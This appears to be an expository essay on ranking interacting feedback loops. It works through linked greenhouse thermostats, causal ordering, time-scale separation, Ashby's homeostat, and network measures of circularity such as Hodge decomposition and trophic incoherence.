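The groups have an order, with E first, then A and B together, then C, then D. Arrows between groups can't form a cycle, because a cycle would merge those groups into one. Neither A nor B ranks above the other, even though only B has a direct arrow to C.

This system has a single top loop, E, even though it contains a cycle. Without E, the top would be a pair of loops, neither above the other. If D gained even a very weak influence on E's reference, all five loops would belong to one group and the order would be lost.

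The groups do not always form a single ranking. If a sixth loop, F, adjusted only C, it would rank above C and D but have no rank relative to E, A or B.

Herbert Simon used a similar procedure in 1952 to order the variables in a set of equations. *Causal Ordering in a Mixed Structure* (Iwasaki, 1988) explains that one solves the smallest sets of equations that can be solved on their own, substitutes the answers into the remaining equations, and repeats. For the five loops, one solves E's equation first, then A's and B's, which must be solved together, and then C's and D's one at a time.

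### Two greenhouses

Suppose the gardener has one greenhouse for orchids and another for ferns, and often moves plants between them. To make the change less of a shock for the plants, she connects the thermostats so that each one's reference rises by half a degree for every degree in the other greenhouse. If the heating always keeps each greenhouse exactly at its reference, the temperatures are

x₁ = a + p·x₂

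x₂ = b + q·x₁

Here x₁ is the temperature of the orchid greenhouse and x₂ that of the fern greenhouse. The settings on the two dials are a and b, and p and q are the strengths of the arrows. Substituting each equation into the other gives

x₁ = (a + pb) / (1 − pq)

x₂ = (b + qa) / (1 − pq)

If the dials read 10 °C and 4 °C and both links have a strength of 0.5, the orchids settle at 16 °C and the ferns at 12 °C. The links make both greenhouses warmer and narrow the difference from 6 degrees to 4.

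The formulas also show where each temperature comes from:

| Greenhouse | Due to the orchid dial | Due to the fern dial | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchids | 13.33 | 2.67 | 16 |
| Ferns | 6.67 | 5.33 | 12 |

The orchid dial is set to 10 degrees but accounts for 13.33 degrees of its own greenhouse's temperature, because some of its effect returns through the ferns' loop. Its 10 degrees add 5 to the ferns' reference, which adds 2.5 to the orchids' reference, and so on in shrinking amounts. The orchid dial also accounts for more than half of the fern temperature. Each loop's reference is therefore partly its own and partly set by the other loop.

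These shares depend on where the temperature scale starts. If she counted degrees from 8 °C instead of from freezing, the orchid greenhouse would be at 8 and the fern greenhouse at 4. The same thermostats would then have dial settings of 6 and 0, and the orchid dial would account entirely for both temperatures. But wherever the scale starts, turning the orchid dial up by 1 degree warms the orchids by 1.33 degrees and the ferns by 0.67.

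The shares make more sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as the strength of a motive. The equations can then represent the gardener's two ends, where a and b are how much she wants health and work for themselves, and p and q are how much she wants each for the sake of the other. If a and b are both zero and the links are weaker than 1, both motives settle at zero, which matches the objection that things valued only as means to each other have no value at all. If only one of a and b is zero, she still has both motives, but she wants one end only for the sake of the other. This is only an analogy, since no one has measured motives on such a scale.

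### Weaker and stronger links

The strength of the links determines whether the two greenhouses have an order, and whether they settle at all.

| p | q | Dial settings | Orchids and ferns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 and 4 | 12 °C and 4 °C |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 and 4 | 16 °C and 12 °C |
| 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | Any two equal temperatures |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 10 and 4 | Both keep rising |

When q is 0, the fern thermostat does not respond to the orchids. The only arrow runs from the fern loop to the orchid loop, so the loops are ordered again, with the fern loop on top. Yet 10 of the 12 degrees in the orchid loop's reference still come from its own dial. A loop can therefore rank below another without having a purely instrumental reference.

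When p and q are both 1 and the dials are at 0, each thermostat uses the other greenhouse's temperature as its target. If both greenhouses start at 12 °C, they stay there, and the same is true at 20 °C. If a draught briefly cools the orchids from 12 °C to 10 °C and both greenhouses respond equally fast, they meet at 11 °C and stay there. The loops keep the two temperatures equal but don't hold them at any particular value, so neither loop has a fixed end. Turning either dial up by 1 degree would leave the pair with no resting point, and both temperatures would climb until the heaters reached full power.

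When pq is greater than 1, every change grows as it goes round the loop. With both links at 1.2, a degree of extra warmth returns as 1.44 degrees. The formulas still give temperatures, about −34 °C for the orchids and −36 °C for the ferns, but the greenhouses won't stay there, because any small departure grows. If they start at ordinary temperatures, they heat up until the heaters reach full power. That maximum power then determines the temperature, regardless of the dial settings.

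One link can also raise a reference while the other lowers it, as in the loops for body temperature and water balance. A change that passes through both links then comes back reversed, which tends to stabilize the two loops, although long delays could make them oscillate.

### Same temperatures, different wiring

Two separate thermostats set to 16 °C and 12 °C would produce the same temperatures as the linked pair. A visitor with a thermometer couldn't tell which arrangement the gardener had, but three experiments give these results:

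| Experiment | Linked thermostats | Separate thermostats |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the orchid dial up by 1 °C | Orchids +1.33, ferns +0.67 | Orchids +1, ferns unchanged |
| Open a window in the orchid greenhouse | Neither changes | Neither changes |
| Disconnect the orchid thermostat and hold that greenhouse 1 °C warmer | Orchids +1, ferns +0.5 | Orchids +1, ferns unchanged |

The visitor learns the most by turning the dial. Turning it up by 1 degree warms the orchids by 1.33 degrees and the ferns by half as much. The ratio between the two means q is 0.5. The orchids' rise of 1.33 degrees means 1 − pq is 0.75, so p is also 0.5. The visitor can then work out the original dial settings from the two temperatures.

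Opening a window is a misleading test of whether the loops are independent. The orchid thermostat turns up the heat and keeps its greenhouse at 16 °C, so the fern loop has nothing to respond to and the loops appear independent. The better a loop controls its quantity, the more this kind of test hides its effect on other loops.

Long records of behavior observed without intervention can mislead too. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a single control loop while a disturbance varied at random. The loop's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the sensor reading that drove it, but −0.999 with the disturbance, which the loop could not sense. Statistical methods for finding causes usually assume that a direct cause produces a correlation. A good control loop breaks this assumption by keeping its sensor reading nearly constant, and more data doesn't help.

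The Test for the Controlled Variable, which Kennaway describes, makes use of this oddity. The experimenter applies a disturbance that should change some quantity. If the quantity barely changes, a control loop is probably holding it steady. An experimenter can therefore use the window to detect the orchid greenhouse's thermostat, but not the link to the ferns.

It is harder to find which loop sets the other's reference in an animal, because the references are inside it and an experimenter can't adjust them directly. The experimenter may have to push one quantity further than its loop can correct and watch how the other loop responds, as researchers did when they infused rabbits with salt.

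### A difference in speed

Two loops that adjust each other can still have an order for a while if one is much slower. Suppose a large water tank gives the orchid greenhouse a time constant of 100 hours, while the fern greenhouse has a time constant of 1 hour. The greenhouses start at 16 °C and 12 °C, and the gardener turns the fern dial up by 1 degree.

| Time since the change | Orchids | Ferns |
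|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| 5 days | +0.39 | +1.20 |
| 30 days | +0.66 | +1.33 |

The orchid and fern loops help to set each other's references, but this is plain only over a period longer than an afternoon, such as a month. For the first few hours, the orchid temperature hardly moves, and the ferns respond to it and to their own dial. Anyone who studied the greenhouses for just an afternoon would conclude that the influence runs only from the orchid loop to the fern loop.

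Iwasaki describes the two simplifications behind such an order. A variable that changes very slowly can count as fixed, and one that adjusts very quickly can count as already settled. Iwasaki's bathtub example shows that the choice of time scale can even reverse an order. Water runs into the tub at a steady rate and leaves through a valve:

- **Over a few seconds**, the amount of water barely changes. The amount determines the pressure at the bottom, and the pressure determines the outflow.
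- **Once the tub has settled**, the outflow must equal the inflow. The outflow then determines how much pressure there must be, and the pressure determines the amount.

Opening the valve wider therefore increases the outflow only at first. In the end the outflow returns to its old value and the tub holds less water.

Engineers rely on differences in speed to keep hierarchies orderly. Skogestad's factor of 4 to 10 between neighbouring loops is typical. *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) gives 3 to 10, and *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) sets a minimum of 5. The same condition applies to models of movement. According to *The cerebellum could solve the motor error problem through error increase prediction* (2014), each level shields those above it from disturbances as long as it is faster.

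Even a designed hierarchy usually carries signals in both directions. In the aircraft control systems that *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes, a slow guidance layer sends a planned path to a fast control layer, which sends back the difference between the planned path and the actual one. If the guidance layer then changes the plan, the influence is circular. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction* proposes a similar arrangement for the body, in which the brain's predictions shift the set points of slower feedback loops and those loops inform the predictions.

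A ranking of loops that depends on their speed doesn't show which loop's end is more important. The orchid loop ranks above the fern loop for an afternoon because of a water tank, and moving the tank to the other greenhouse would reverse the ranking.

### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed the homeostat, a machine made of four units that adjusted one another. Each unit had a pivoted magnet on top and sent out a current in proportion to how far the magnet had turned from the centre. The currents from the other three units pushed on its magnet. Ashby could set the direction and strength of each link between units. With some settings the magnets returned to the centre after a push, and with others they swung away faster and faster.

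Ashby then let the machine change its own settings. When a magnet turned by about 45°, a stepping switch in its unit moved to another of 25 positions. Each position gave the unit's incoming links different values, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept stepping until the magnet came back within the limit. The four switches together had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

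In one experiment with two units, Ashby reversed the link from unit 1 to unit 2 by hand, which made the magnets unstable. Unit 1's switch then moved one step, which happened to reverse the link from unit 2 to unit 1 and made the pair stable again. This can work because, in the greenhouse equations, reversing either link changes the sign of pq, so reversing both restores it. When Ashby repeated the experiment, the switch needed three steps to find a stable setting.

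He also tied two magnets together with a light glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The switches found settings that kept the magnets stable with the fibre in place, but when he removed it, the machine became unstable.

No unit in the homeostat was in charge of the others, but the machine still had something like ends and means. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes it as a slow loop around a fast one. The fast loop moves the magnets, and the slow loop changes the links only when the fast loop fails to keep a magnet within fixed limits. The limits are therefore like ends, and the links are like means that the machine discards when they fail.

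A diagram of arrows between the four magnets would miss this difference because it would leave out the limits. Adding the limits would show four fixed points, none above the others, that nothing in the machine adjusts. A circle of loops can therefore work towards fixed ends. But the builder chose those ends, as with Brooks's robots, and the machine does not show that an animal's nervous system has such limits.

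### How circular is a network?

The arrow map doesn't record how strong each influence is, so it can't show whether a network is slightly circular or almost entirely so. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) give a way to measure how circular a network is. They developed it to rank items such as films from incomplete ratings, but it works for any set of pairwise strengths.

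The method gives each loop a score and divides the strength of each link into a ranked part, which is the difference between the two loops' scores, and a circular part, which is the remainder. The scores are the ones that minimize the sum of the squared remainders.

Suppose A adjusts B with strength 2, B adjusts C with strength 2, and C adjusts A with strength 1. The score differences around the circle must add up to zero, since the last one returns to the starting score. The strengths add up to 5, so the whole total is circular, and the best fit spreads it evenly as 5/3 per link.

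| Link | Strength | Ranked part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| B to C | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| C to A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| Sum of squares | 9 | 2/3 | 25/3 |

The circular part makes up 25/27 of the squared strength, or about 93%. The scores rank A first, then B, then C, but this ranking accounts for only the remaining 7%.

In larger networks, Jiang and colleagues also distinguish circles of three from longer ones. If most of the circularity comes from circles of three, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, but that of widely separated items may be reliable. In their example, gourmets might not agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. For McCulloch's kind of evidence, the method could therefore also show how much of an animal's pattern of choices a common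 scale can explain.

One of its two weaknesses as a test for cycles of control is that it can find circularity where the arrows form no cycle. If the link between A and C is reversed, so that A adjusts both B and C, the network is a hierarchy, but a third of its squared strength still counts as circular. The scores could fit perfectly only if A's effect on C had a strength of 4, the sum of the other two strengths.

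The method can also miss a real cycle, because it uses only the net strength between two items. The greenhouse thermostats influence each other equally, so their net strength is zero, leaving nothing to split. *Urban spatial structures from human flow by Hodge–Kodaira decomposition* removes two-way movement before applying the method to people's journeys across cities.

MacKay, Johnson and Sansom (2020), in *How directed is a directed network?*, offer a measure that keeps both directions. It gives each item a level, h, chosen so that every link comes as close as possible to climbing exactly one level. The incoherence score is then

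F₀ = Σ w(h_to − h_from − 1)² / Σ w

where w is the strength of a link and the sums cover all the links. The score is 0 if every link climbs exactly one level and 1 if the best available levels are all the same. For two items that influence each other with strengths p and q, it works out as 4pq/(p + q)².

| Network | Cycle? | Circular share of squared strength | F₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B and B to C, strength 2 each | No | 0 | 0 |
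| The same, plus A to C with strength 1 | No | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| The same, but C to A instead of A to C | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| The two greenhouses | Yes | Undefined | 1 |

Both measures account for the direction of links, so they can distinguish McCulloch's circle from his hierarchy, which Pathak and colleagues' index of brain layers could not do. If all three links in each net are equally strong, both measures give 1 for the circle and 0.11 for the hierarchy.

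MacKay and colleagues found a score of 0.08 for a food web in a Scottish estuary, where the links run from prey to predator, and 0.63 for trade between sectors of the US economy in 2015. *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) later applied the measure to models of how seizures spread in the brain.

The score also depends on the choice of units when the loops control different kinds of quantity. Suppose one loop controls temperature in degrees and the other controls water in litres, with links of 0.5 degrees per litre and 0.5 litres per degree. The score is 1, so the pair seems to have no ranking. If water is measured in millilitres instead, the links become 0.0005 and 500, and the score falls almost to 0, as if the temperature loop ranked far above the water loop. The product pq is 0.25 in either case. Before comparing such links, a researcher could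 express each quantity as a fraction of its normal range.

### Where the model stops working

In the greenhouse equations, the links have the same strength at every temperature. Suppose instead that each thermostat has a reference of 10 °C but switches to 20 °C whenever the other greenhouse is above 15 °C. Both greenhouses can now rest at 10 °C or both at 20 °C. Which pair occurs depends on their history, so there is no fixed way to divide these temperatures between the two loops. A small test would also miss the link. When both greenhouses are at 10 °C, turning one dial up by 1 degree leaves the other greenhouse unchanged, but turning it up by 6 degrees switches both to their higher references.

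Economists face a similar problem when two people affect each other's behavior. *Simultaneous Causality* (2021) notes that nonlinear equations for such cases have a unique solution only under extra conditions.

Links may also be active only some of the time. For example, the fern thermostat might respond to the orchids only by day and the orchid thermostat to the ferns only by night, with each keeping its last reference while its link is off. Only one link is active at a time, so there is always a ranking, but over a full day and night each thermostat still influences the other. With the original dial settings, and with the orchids starting at 10 °C and the ferns at 4 °C, the ferns warm to 9 °C on the first day and the orchids to 14.5 °C on the first night. Within three days the orchids are within a tenth of a degree of 16 °C, where they also settled when the links were permanent. A map of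 such a system has to include the conditions and the period it covers.

The result also depends on what counts as one loop. Treating A and B in the five-loop example as a single controller leaves a simple line from E to D. Merging loops can also create an apparent cycle, as it did when "warmth" referred to two of the barn's controllers.

Anatomy doesn't always show where one loop ends and another begins, because a loop may run through the outside world. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) quotes Ashby, who wrote that from a functional point of view "the division of the system into 'organism' and environment becomes vague".

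The strength of the connections can help decide whether to treat loops as one unit. Simon and the economist Albert Ando showed that if variables interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them, a long-term analysis can treat each group as a unit. This justifies merging A and B to study how they affect C over a long period, but not to determine which of the two depends on the other. For that question, it makes sense to count two loops as separate if an experimenter can disconnect either one and the other still holds its quantity at a reference. The two greenhouse thermostats are separate by this criterion.
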